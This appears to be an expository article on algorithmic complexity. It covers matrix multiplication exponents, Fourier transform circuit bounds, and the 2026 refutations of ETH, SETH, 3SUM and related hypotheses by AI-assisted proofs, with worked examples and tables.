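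Multiplying 2-by-2 matrices this way takes at least seven products, as *Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication* (2024) notes, so a better exponent requires larger blocks. Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 49 products. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers, which lowers the exponent to about 2.792, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). For matrices with 1,024 rows, it uses about 10% fewer products than Strassen's method. However, it also multiplies by complex constants, which takes more arithmetic than multiplying by ordinary ones. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) describes a way to convert such methods to ordinary numbers, or to prove that no equivalent version exists.

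### From 2.81 to 2.37

By 2025 the exponent 2.792 was far from the record, because theorists had found less direct ways to save multiplications. In 1979 Dario Bini and colleagues used approximate formulas whose error vanishes as a parameter shrinks. These formulas need fewer multiplications, and a program can combine several of them to recover the exact answer. Arnold Schönhage then showed that computing several unrelated matrix products together can lower the exponent much further.

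Strassen's laser method, from 1986, starts with an expression that takes little computation but isn't a matrix product. It combines a huge number of copies of the expression and sets many of the variables to zero, until only separate matrix products remain. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd used the method to reach an exponent of 2.3755, published in 1990.

Later researchers refined the same approach for decades and gained very little. By 2024 they had lowered the bound on the exponent to 2.371339. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, then treated the choice of how to combine the copies as a problem with about seven million adjustable numbers. They used machine learning methods to lower the bound to 2.371177. Zadeh (2026), in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*,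 lowered it to 2.37115924.

| Year | Researchers | Exponent | Saving over schoolbook at 10,000 rows, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807 | 6-fold |
| 1979 | Bini and colleagues | 2.780 | 8-fold |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 | 82-fold |
| 1986 | Strassen | 2.479 | 121-fold |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.3755 | 315-fold |
| August 2026 | Dupont and colleagues | 2.37118 | 328-fold |
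| October 2026 | Zadeh | 2.37116 | 328-fold |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 | 1,000-fold |

News reports disagree about which record OpenAI's model broke. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* gives 2.371055 as the best bound by 2024, and NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* describes 2.371177 as OpenAI's own October result. The papers contradict both. The 2.371177 bound is from Dupont and colleagues, and it was the best published bound when OpenAI's model finished its manuscript, dated October 2. Zadeh's paper set a new record on October 6, but OpenAI released its manuscript the same day and broke it.

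Nobody runs any of these later algorithms. The laser method approaches its exponent only as the number of copies grows without limit, and the matrices grow with it. At practical sizes, the extra additions and bookkeeping outweigh the savings from doing fewer multiplications. Zadeh notes that we can't determine from the exponent alone how large the matrices must be before such an algorithm becomes faster. Even if constant factors didn't matter, all the progress from 1990 until Zadeh's paper would save only about 6% of the work on matrices with a million rows.

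### How polynomials gave 9/4

OpenAI's proof starts from polynomials. The product of two polynomials with *a* coefficients each has 2*a* − 1 coefficients. Schoolbook multiplication takes *a*² multiplications. Multiplying the polynomials' values point by point, as Schönhage and Strassen's method for integers does, takes only 2*a* − 1 multiplications, not counting those by fixed constants.

The proof works out how much matrix multiplication is hidden in many copies of a polynomial product. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, give a simplified version. They define a score, P(a, b), for the product of polynomials with a and b coefficients. A higher score means that the product yields more matrix multiplication. The argument needs three facts about it:

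- P(1, b) = b.
- Each coefficient added to one polynomial raises the score by no more than the previous one did.
- P(a, 4a − 1) is at least three times P(a, a), because the longer product contains three of the shorter ones.

When a = 10, lengthening one polynomial from 10 to 39 coefficients at least triples the score, so the 29 new coefficients add at least twice the original score. The first adds at least as much as any other, so it adds at least 2/29 of the original score, or about 7%. Lengthening the other polynomial by one adds roughly another 7%. In general, lengthening both by one raises the score by a fraction of about 4/(3a), so the score grows as a^(4/3). *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) uses the same reasoning in another short proof.

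The score also has an upper limit. A polynomial product takes only 2a − 1 multiplications, so if it contained too much matrix multiplication, it would give a way to multiply matrices faster than is possible. If ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication, the score is therefore at most (2a − 1)^(3/ω). For large a, the score can grow as a^(4/3) only if 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, which means ω ≤ 9/4.

Much of this could have been found decades earlier. Doğan and colleagues apply their main inequality to an expression that Strassen studied in 1987 and get an exponent of 2.3211 in a few lines. That is lower than any exponent the laser method had produced in 40 years.

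The original proof takes 13 pages and does not construct an algorithm. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of OpenAI's October release, notes that the proof gives "no competitive finite matrix size". Other researchers soon constructed explicit algorithms. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives fixed formulas like Strassen's, for much larger blocks, with exponents as close to 9/4 as desired. OpenAI had proved the bound only for complex numbers, and several papers extended it to every field, meaning any number system with the usual addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

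*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) proved that no combination of the proof's ingredients can give an exponent below 9/4. This did not rule out a better method with other ingredients. Researchers had proved similar barriers for the laser method, and a method based on polynomials avoided them.

### The matching lower bound

On November 24 OpenAI released a 111-page preprint, *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, which proves that no exact algorithm in its model of computation can achieve an exponent below 9/4. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that Scott Aaronson was less surprised by the value 9/4 than by a proof that the exponent is above 2 at all. Earlier lower bounds for general matrix multiplication were small multiples of n², which are compatible with an exponent of 2.

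The model is an arithmetic circuit, which treats the matrix entries as variables, combines them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and must produce an exact formula for every entry of the product. The preprint also shows that, for every n, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions between values that depend on the input, not counting additions. For n = 1,024, this lower bound is about 3 million, while Strassen's method uses about 282 million. For n up to 16, the bound is no higher than n².

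The proof begins with the seemingly unrelated task of checking whether a list contains repeats. One way is to sort the list, which puts equal items next to each other, and then compare neighbours. Sorting 7, 3, 9, 3 gives 3, 3, 7, 9, where the first two items match. A sorting network sorts the list with a fixed pattern of comparisons and swaps, which a designer can build from small components joined by wires.

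If the exponent were below 9/4, the formulas for fast matrix multiplication would let us compress many of these networks, each working on its own list, into one smaller network. The lists would share table lookups, and groups of wires would meet at fewer junctions. The preprint measures a network's size by counting its wires and junctions, with each junction handling at most three bits. Repeating the compression would eventually bring this count below a lower bound that the preprint proves for this kind of list checking, so the exponent can't be below 9/4.

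Lean has verified that the exponent is 9/4 for square matrices. According to early reports, the formal proof excluded circuits that use division, but Kasanmascheff reports that it now includes them. OpenAI has not formalised the limit of half of n^(9/4) for each matrix size. In September, the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun had announced a construction with an exponent of 2 over every field. His claim contradicts OpenAI's, and only OpenAI's has a computer-checked proof.

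A circuit of this kind can't use a number's individual digits, but an algorithm that can may need fewer multiplications. For example, one multiplication is enough to find 1 × 5 + 2 × 7, because 201 × 507 = 101,907 and the middle two digits are the answer, 19. The trick doesn't make matrix multiplication fast on a real computer, because longer numbers take longer to multiply. But it shows that the lower bound, like the one for sorting by comparisons, applies only to the operations it counts.

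According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че е решена десетилетна математическа загадка за умножението на матрици*, the preprint's lower bound of n^(9/4) also applies to some approximate methods. It holds for border rank, the number of products in formulas like Bini's, whose error can be made as small as the user wants. It does not cover programs that accept a fixed amount of error.

A program that uses random numbers can check a matrix product in about n² steps. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (2026) proves that checking without randomness has the same exponent as computing the product. If OpenAI's lower bound for each size holds, random numbers lower the exponent for checking from 9/4 to 2.

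### The hidden result about lists

Ryan Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that the argument about lists contains a lower bound for Boolean circuits: n(log n)^a gates for some positive constant a. Theorists have known since the 1940s that most problems need enormous circuits, because there are far more problems than small circuits. But they could not prove this for particular problems people care about. Norbert Blum proved a lower bound of 3n gates for one problem in 1984, and by 2022 the record for general circuits was only 3.1n. *A (17/7-o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026), from the same month as OpenAI's preprint, proves a bound of about 2.43n for a standard logic problem.

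The new bound eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of n, but possibly only for very long lists. If a were 0.1 and the constant factor 1, it would exceed 3.1n only when n reached about 2^82,000. The bound matters because it shows that such a proof is possible. Fakti reports that Zamir described the preprint as long and hard to follow, and was unsure whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed the result before publication. OpenAI did not formalise it as a separate theorem. A preprint devoted to it appeared on December 4.

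### The fast Fourier transform

The Fourier transform also multiplies by a matrix, but a fixed one with a great deal of structure. It takes N samples of a signal and works out how strongly each of N frequencies is present. Suppose a weather station records 10, 14, 20 and 16 degrees at midnight, 6 am, noon and 6 pm. Calling these readings x0, x1, x2 and x3, and writing i for the square root of −1, the transform is:

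- X0 = x0 + x1 + x2 + x3
- X1 = x0 − i·x1 − x2 + i·x3
- X2 = x0 − x1 + x2 − x3
- X3 = x0 + i·x1 − x2 − i·x3

Computing each line separately takes 12 additions and subtractions. James Cooley and John Tukey's fast Fourier transform, from 1965, takes eight because it computes each part the lines share once and reuses it. It first computes x0 + x2 = 30, x0 − x2 = −10, x1 + x3 = 30 and x1 − x3 = −2. Then X0 is 30 + 30 = 60, X2 is 30 − 30 = 0, X1 is −10 + 2i and X3 is −10 − 2i. X0 is four times the average temperature, X1 gives the size and timing of the daily cycle, and X2 shows that no cycle repeats twice a day.

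For longer signals, the method transforms the even-numbered and odd-numbered samples separately and combines the results, splitting each half again in the same way. As *Numerical and analytical strategies to propagate correlated uncertainties* (2026) explains, this takes log N stages, each with N/2 small combining steps like those above. The total grows as N log N, whereas the direct method takes about N² steps. For a signal of 2^30 samples, the example in *On the Fast Fourier Transform on SU(2)* (2026), the method takes about 3 × 10^10 steps instead of 10^18. Cooley and Tukey wanted this speed partly to detect underground nuclear tests in seismic recordings.

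A proof supported the belief that N log N was optimal. *Implementing FFTs in Practice* (2026) cites two early papers on the subject, by Jacques Morgenstern and Christos Papadimitriou. Morgenstern's proof applies to circuits in which every step adds two earlier results, after multiplying each by a weight no larger than 1. The determinant of a set of N results measures the volume they span. The inputs span a volume of 1, and each step can at most double the largest volume that any N results span. The outputs of the Fourier transform span a volume of N^(N/2), so such a circuit needs at least (N/2) log N steps to compute them. The fast Fourier transform takes twice that many, so it can be improved by at most a factor of two.

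The weak point was the limit on the weights. In a manuscript dated September 25, 2026, OpenAI's model used circuits with weights of any size to reduce the growth rate to N(log N)^(1−δ) for a small positive δ. As with integer multiplication, volunteers then competed to increase δ. In *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, Yao and Liu (2026) raised it to 0.0030201659, which is 5.9 × 10^-9 above the previous certified value. Ignoring constant factors, their method saves about 0.9% of the work on a million samples. It also combines 11,640 copies of a building block, which Yao and Liu acknowledge affects the constant factor.

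OpenAI's next result, in late November, was much stronger. It brings the exponent on the logarithm as close to one half as desired, so the number of steps is roughly N√(log N). The circuit shares work between outputs, predicts many of their values with little computation, and then corrects the errors, so the answer is exact.

A nearly matching lower bound shows that any circuit of additions and fixed weights needs at least a constant times N√(log N) steps to compute the Fourier transform, however large the weights. A smaller circuit would split the transform into two parts. Short paths would link each output to only a few inputs, and long paths would pass through a few shared intermediate results. The proof shows that the Fourier transform can't be the sum of two such parts. Lean has verified both bounds, and the lower bound also holds on average for circuits that process many signals together.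 Whether a circuit can reach N√(log N), up to a constant factor, remains open.

For a million samples, log N is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the possible saving is about 4.5-fold if the two methods have equal constants, which is unlikely. Programmers have spent decades reducing the constant in the ordinary method, which now uses 3.75N log N arithmetic operations for lengths that are powers of two. Morgenstern's argument also implies that the weights must grow with N, and rounding can reduce accuracy when large terms cancel.

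### How much room there was

In 2011 people usually quoted Coppersmith and Winograd's exponent as 2.376. No one had ruled out an exponent of 2, which would have made multiplication 32 times faster at 10,000 rows and 180 times faster at a million, ignoring constants. Lowering the exponent from 2.376 to 2.25 makes it about 3 times faster at 10,000 rows and 6 times faster at a million, and the exponent can't fall any further.

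The sceptic was therefore right that matrix multiplication could improve little beyond the best algorithm of the time, and there was even less room than he had reason to believe. Many experts had overestimated the room for improvement by conjecturing that the exponent was 2, although the common view of integer multiplication and the Fourier transform had underestimated how much those could improve. His critics can fairly reply that he had no proof, and that a 3-fold or 6-fold gap would matter a great deal if anyone could use it.

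Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) published *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* on their blog, Computational Complexity, on October 25, between the two results on matrices. A long period without progress turned out to be poor evidence that a result is optimal. The matrix multiplication exponent barely changed for 36 years and then fell by 0.12 in a single paper. Proofs that one technique had reached its limit were no more reliable, since the barrier for the polynomial method marked the true limit but those for the laser method did not.

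The sceptic's conclusion is weaker if we compare the lower bound with the programs people run, which use the schoolbook method or a few levels of Strassen's. Compared with the schoolbook method's n³ operations, the lower bound still allows a 1,000-fold saving for matrices with 10,000 rows. Nobody knows how to get near that on a real machine, and a practical method with an exponent of 2.5 would help users more than the theoretical one with 2.25.

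So far nobody has found a case where the new algorithm is faster in practice, according to a summary quoted by thezvi. A likely reason is that the simple inequality behind the 9/4 bound beats the old record of 2.371 only for polynomials with around 390,000 coefficients, and the algorithm then has to combine many copies of their product. Doğan and colleagues prove a sharper inequality, which would reduce this number, but nobody has published a competitive constant factor. The new method would overtake Strassen's for matrices with about 240,000 rows if its constant were 1,000 times his, and nearly 60 billion rows if it were a million times his.

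Neural networks tolerate small errors, so AI developers have easier ways to reduce computation. Many AI chips can do about twice as many multiplications per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. That doubling is most of the threefold speed-up that the new exponent would theoretically give for matrices with 10,000 rows.

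## Hardness assumptions behind claims of optimality, 1999 to November 2026

Proved lower bounds like the one for matrix multiplication are rare, so many claims that an algorithm is near-optimal rely on conditional lower bounds, which depend on unproved assumptions. In October and November 2026, AI systems disproved several of the most widely used assumptions, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which the sceptic of 2011 had cited. They also proved a conjecture that many researchers had doubted. The disproofs removed the support for many claims of optimality, though those claims may still be true.

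### 3-SAT and what P versus NP leaves open

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins at most three variables or their opposites with "or". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Here is a formula with three variables:

- x or y or z
- not x or not y or z
- not x or y or not z
- x or not y or not z

Each clause rules out one of the eight possible assignments. For example, "x or y or z" rules out making all three variables false. The four clauses together leave four solutions, one of which makes x true and y and z false. With 100 variables, a three-variable clause still rules out an eighth of the assignments, but there are about 10^30 assignments, and the eighths ruled out by different clauses overlap in complicated ways.

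3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose answers are quick to check. This is because a formula can describe the whole run of any program that checks answers. The formula has one variable for each bit of the computer's memory at each step, and its clauses force each step to follow from the one before. Any solution to the formula then contains an answer that passes the check.

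A proof that P and NP differ would rule out only polynomial-time algorithms, so the best algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables could still take n^(log n) steps or 2^n. For 100 variables, that is about 2 × 10^13 steps or 10^30.

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a more precise limit, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). It states that, for some fixed ε above zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in 2^(εn) steps. The strong version, SETH, states that the best possible running time approaches 2^n as the permitted clause length grows, which would make trying every assignment close to optimal.

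Slow progress made both hypotheses plausible. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026) traces the record to a 1998 method that goes through the variables in random order, gives each one a value if a few clauses force it, and otherwise flips a coin. For formulas with n variables and a single solution, this took about 1.308^n steps. By August 2026, the record for all 3-SAT formulas was about 1.307^n, and the latest improvement had changed only the eighth decimal place. For 100 variables, that is about 4 × 10^11 steps, far fewer than the roughly 10^30 needed to try every assignment, but the number still grows exponentially with n.

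### How SETH protected a textbook algorithm

Fine-grained complexity, which Vassilevska Williams surveys in *Some Open Problems in Fine-Grained Complexity*, studies problems that have an easy algorithm whose exponent nobody can lower. Edit distance is a standard example. The textbook method fills in a table with an entry for every pair of positions in the two strings, computing each entry from three of its neighbours. Two strings of three billion letters, about the length of the human genome, need 9 × 10^18 entries. At a billion entries a second, that would take about 285 years.

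To argue that no much faster method exists, researchers showed how to turn a SAT formula into an edit-distance problem. Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, sets out the steps for a formula with N variables:

1. Split the variables into two halves and list all 2^(N/2) assignments for each half.
2. For each assignment, write a row of bits, one per clause. The bit is 0 if the assignment already satisfies the clause and 1 if it does not.
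3. Look for a row from each list such that the two never have a 1 in the same place. Together, those two assignments satisfy every clause.

Zhou's example has the clauses "x1 or y1", "not x1 or y2" and "x2 or not y1". Making x1 false and x2 true gives the row 1, 0, 0. Making y1 true and y2 false gives 0, 1, 1. These two rows have no 1 in the same position, so the combination satisfies the formula. Making both y1 and y2 false instead gives 1, 1, 0. This row and the x row both start with a 1, because neither set of values satisfies "x1 or y1".

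Finding such a pair of rows is called the Orthogonal Vectors problem. Comparing every row in one list with every row in the other takes 2^N comparisons, which is no better than trying every assignment. In 2015, Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk showed how to encode the two lists as two strings whose edit distance falls below a certain threshold exactly when a suitable pair exists. Each string has about 2^(N/2) letters, ignoring a factor that grows much more slowly.

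An edit-distance program that took n^1.9 steps would therefore solve the formula in about 2^(0.95N) steps, however long its clauses were. If SETH is true, this is impossible, and the textbook algorithm is near-optimal in the sense that its exponent can't be lowered below 2. The argument doesn't rule out a speed-up by a factor of log n, and it doesn't apply to approximate answers.

Similar arguments made quadratic time look unavoidable for the attention step in language models. Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues showed in 2022 that, if SETH is true, exact attention needs about n² steps for n tokens, and so do some approximations. In 2023, Alman and Song showed that the difficulty depends on the size of the numbers involved. Each attention score comes from multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results, which is also a way to check two rows for a shared 1. Attention then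 applies an exponential function, which magnifies differences between scores. If the numbers in the lists can exceed roughly √(log n), one special pair of tokens can noticeably change the output, so a fast attention program could find that pair. If the numbers stay well below that size, a simple polynomial approximates the exponential closely enough to compute attention in nearly n steps. For a million tokens, √(log n) is only about 4, ignoring constants.

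### The refutation

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes both ETH and SETH. One of its models found the proof ten days earlier, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The algorithm counts the solutions of a formula, which is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the algorithm makes no random choices and needs only polynomial memory.

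*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) gives the claimed algorithm's running time as 2^(c × n/√(log n)) for formulas with n variables and a bounded number of clauses per variable, where c is a constant. For other formulas, the exponent has an extra factor of log log n. Because √(log n) grows faster than log log n, the exponent in both cases eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which ETH rules out.

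Counting solutions is much easier when a formula splits into parts. If 100 variables form two groups of 50 and no clause links the groups, a program can count the solutions for each group and multiply the two counts. That takes about 2 × 2^50 trials instead of 2^100. Hard formulas don't split like this, so one of OpenAI's methods changes the formula gradually, using a number T. At T = 0 it is the original formula, and at certain other values it nearly splits. The count is a polynomial in T, so the algorithm can compute it at the values where counting is easy and use the results to find the count at T = 0.

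Dias and Lima illustrate this with the clauses "a or b" and "b or c", which have five solutions. The method replaces b in "b or c" with (1 − T) × b + T × c. At T = 1 the second clause becomes "c or c", so the clauses no longer share a variable and their counts can be multiplied. "a or b" has three solutions and "c or c" has one, which gives a count of 3. As T goes from 0 to 1, the count follows the line 5 − 2T. The algorithm uses the value 3 and the slope −2 at T = 1 to recover the correct count, 5. Larger formulas need many values of T and higher-order rates of change, and computing those takes much of the work. OpenAI's best bound comes from a different method, which combines small tables along a network.

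Anthropic announced its own refutation a few hours after OpenAI. Its model had found the proof the same day, October 16, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains that the algorithm turns the formula into a set of tables, each linked to all the others, and adds up a product over every setting of the links. The amount of computation depends heavily on the order in which a program combines the tables. Anthropic's algorithm rewrites the total as many smaller sums, some added and some subtracted, and chooses an order for each that needs little computation. It then merges groups of tables and repeats the process. Each extra round squares the number of tables, which doubles its logarithm, and divides the exponent by about √2, so the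 running time contains a √(log n) term.

Both companies used Lean to check their proofs. OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly slower running time than its paper, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, but still refutes ETH. Fortnow and Gasarch's blog covered the result that week, and within days other researchers were working out how large a formula must be for the new algorithms to be faster than older ones.

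Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to organise an independent review, but asked people not to treat their involvement as certification. Williams had doubted ETH for years and felt vindicated, according to The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*. Paturi was surprised, but said that the research built around the hypothesis would not disappear. Impagliazzo would have preferred a person to find the proof and explain their thinking, and he worried that researchers might mainly be left checking what AI discovers. Geekweek reports that he was also shocked that everything had happened on the same day.

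### Which problems became easier

A reduction from SAT to edit distance turns a fast edit-distance program into a fast SAT program, but not the reverse. The refutation of SETH therefore removed a proof that edit distance needs quadratic time without supplying a faster algorithm.

*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) notes that nobody knows how to use the new SAT algorithms to solve Orthogonal Vectors in n^1.9 steps. The conjecture that no algorithm can solve it that fast remains open. If the conjecture is true, edit distance still needs quadratic time, and the bounds for attention also hold because their reductions can start from Orthogonal Vectors too. Chukhin proved a version of the conjecture for circuits with only a fixed number of layers, but ordinary programs don't have this restriction.

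SAT also still offers some support. OpenAI's and Anthropic's algorithms require a fixed limit on clause length. For clauses of any length, nobody has found an algorithm that takes 2^(0.99n) steps, even allowing an extra factor that is a power of the number of clauses. The steps Zhou describes work for clauses of any length, so if no such algorithm exists, edit distance requires quadratic time. But this is much weaker evidence than people thought they had in September, because SETH had been a main reason to believe the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture.

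Problems that a program can translate into 3-SAT without adding too many variables did become easier, at least in theory. One example in *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) is vertex cover, which asks for the fewest points in a network that touch every link. The new algorithms don't seem to help when the chosen points must also form a connected group, because a natural way to describe this in 3-SAT takes about n log n variables for n points. With that many variables, the new running time has an exponent of about n√(log n), which makes it slower than trying all 2^n sets of points.

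The sceptic had cited the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) as a limit on both graph colouring and the travelling salesman problem. Colouring a graph with three colours now has a subexponential algorithm. The travelling salesman problem probably does not get a similar speed-up, because a tour must also be connected.

The refutation also has a consequence for NP as a whole. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, shows that if a machine can guess an answer and check it in t steps, an ordinary machine can find an answer in about 2^(t/√(log t)) steps, ignoring constants and a log log t factor in the exponent. Trying every guess, the usual method, takes time exponential in t. Proving that P equals NP would require reducing the number of steps to a fixed power of t, so that question remains open.

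Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers relied on ETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of those papers' results still hold in a slightly weaker form under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. If it is true, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99 or 0.999. The new algorithms don't contradict it because they divide the exponent n by √(log n), which grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

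For example, ETH implies that finding a round trip through all n points of a network whose links never cross takes time exponential in √n. The Satisfiability Hypothesis gives a weaker bound, ruling out time 2^(n^0.49). Brunner and colleagues can't recover from it bounds that depend on logarithmic factors in the exponent. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) rebuilds some lower bounds from a different assumption, that the time needed to find k points in a network that are all linked to one another must include the network's size raised to an exponent that grows with k.

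### 3SUM, shortest paths and a replacement that lasted weeks

Two other widely used assumptions had already failed on October 5. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. A program can sort the numbers and, for each one, search from both ends of the list for two others that complete the sum, which takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points. The textbook method tries each point in turn as a stop between every pair, which takes about n³ steps. Researchers had assumed that no algorithm could lower either exponent.

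Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, gave algorithms that take n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for all-pairs shortest paths (APSP). Anthropic's model Claude discovered the central algorithm and verified the main results in Lean. The central algorithm solves a problem about triangles in networks. Researchers had already reduced both 3SUM and APSP to this problem and had taken those reductions as evidence that it was hard. Combined with the new algorithm, the same reductions give faster algorithms for both.

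The same reductions speed up many related problems, such as comparing tree-like RNA structures, but the gains are tiny. Ignoring constants, the new 3SUM exponent saves about 1% of the work on a million numbers and would halve the work only for about 2^1250 numbers. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, soon found a different algorithm and extended the approach to sums of five, seven or any other odd count of numbers.

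The result affected problems whose hardness had depended on 3SUM in the same way as it affected edit distance. One such problem is deciding whether a rod-shaped robot can move from one place to another among n obstacles. Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, tried to restore its quadratic lower bound with a new assumption about finding four or more evenly spaced numbers in a set. The proof uses several parallel walls, each with a hole for every number in the set. The rod is so long that it must pass through all the walls at once, so the holes it uses must lie on a straight line. When the walls are equally far apart, the numbers matching those holes are evenly spaced.

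Fischer considered the new assumption trustworthy partly because methods like Strassen's had never worked on problems of this type. Within weeks, *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refuted it with an algebraic algorithm. Almost all of the result came from AI, mainly in a long chat with ChatGPT. The rod problem still has no faster algorithm, and neither assumption now supports a quadratic lower bound for it.

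| Assumption | What it supported | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ETH | Exponential time for 3-SAT and three-colouring | False |
| SETH | Quadratic time for edit distance and attention | False |
| 3SUM | Quadratic time for many geometric problems | False |
| All-pairs shortest paths | Cubic time for many network problems | False |
| Evenly spaced numbers | Replacement for 3SUM in geometry | False |
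| Orthogonal Vectors | Quadratic time for edit distance and attention | Open |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | Slightly weaker versions of many ETH bounds | Open |
| P differs from NP | No polynomial time for NP-complete problems | Open |

Every refuted assumption in the table ruled out even tiny improvements on a particular growth rate, so one such improvement was enough to disprove it. The assumption that P and NP differ is much harder to disprove this way, because it allows any improvement that stops short of polynomial time.

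### Why SAT solvers have not changed

When the new algorithms become useful depends on the constant c. Suppose an algorithm took exactly 2^(c × n/√(log n)) steps, with logarithms to base 2. The older 3-SAT method takes 1.307^n steps, which is about 2^(0.386n). The new one wins when √(log n) is larger than c/0.386:

| Constant c | Variables needed to beat 1.307^n |
|---|---|
| 1 | 105 |
| 2 | 118 million |
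| 3 | about 2^60 |
| 5 | more than 2^167 |

Even with c = 1, the benefit would be small. A computer that can perform 2^60 steps could solve any 3-SAT formula with up to 155 variables using the old method and up to 162 using the new one. At 1,000 variables, the new method would be about 2^69 times faster but would still take around 2^317 steps. People who solve much larger formulas still rely on those formulas' structure.

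The constants in the published proofs are far larger. Dias and Lima traced them through OpenAI's best bound and compared that bound with the time needed to try every assignment. For formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees a speed-up only when the total number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits, which makes the formula too large for any computer to store.

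Majdoddin compared Anthropic's algorithm with the best earlier ones for counting solutions when there are as many clauses as variables. The original version beats them only above about 2^33,858 clauses. Majdoddin lowered this threshold to about 2^420, still far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. For general 3-SAT, the estimated threshold is 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables even after the improvements.

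A practical speed-up would need a new idea, because better constants alone won't close this gap. Majdoddin's analysis indicates that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can give a speed-up on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. OpenAI's algorithm is outside this class, but its constants are so large that its estimated crossover point is even higher.

### A conjecture that turned out to be true

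OpenAI's release of October 6 included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns equations that each fix the difference between two variables, where every variable takes one of p values that wrap around like the hours on a clock. With p = 5, for instance, the equations might be x − y = 2, y − z = 1 and x − z = 4. Setting z = 0, y = 1 and x = 3 satisfies the first two equations but not the third.

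If all the equations can be satisfied at once, the problem is easy, because the value of one variable determines the value of every variable linked to it. According to the conjecture, a few contradictions make the problem extremely hard. Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, presents it as the claim that, for a sufficiently large p, finding an assignment that satisfies just 1% of the equations is NP-hard even when some assignment satisfies 99%. The proof reduces 3-SAT to this problem, and *What the Machine Invented* notes that it works for thresholds arbitrarily close to 100% and 0%.

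Lean has verified the proof. Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, studied the proof with Khot and other specialists. She sees its main innovation as a new way of encoding information, together with a test that adds random noise. The noise rarely affects a valid encoding but exposes invalid ones.

The conjecture matters for algorithms that find approximate answers. The Max-Cut problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a method that places the points on a high-dimensional sphere, pushes linked points apart, and cuts the sphere in half at random. For three points that are all linked, the best arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart on a circle. A random cut separates any two of them with probability 120/180, so on average it cuts two of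 the three links, the most any division can cut.

On any network, the method cuts on average at least 87.8% as many links as the best possible division. Before October 2026, researchers had proved only that guaranteeing more than about 94.1% was NP-hard. Later work had shown that the Unique Games Conjecture would close the gap, so if P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed improvement on 87.8%. Aaronson adds that OpenAI's release also contains proofs of such limits for Max-Cut and a large class of related problems without using the conjecture.

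A very simple algorithm for vertex cover repeatedly picks a link that no chosen point touches yet and chooses both its ends. Any solution must include at least one of those ends, so the algorithm never chooses more than twice as many points as necessary. The conjecture also implies that, if P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed improvement on that factor of two. This supports the sceptic's suggestion that researchers quickly get close to the best possible approximation.

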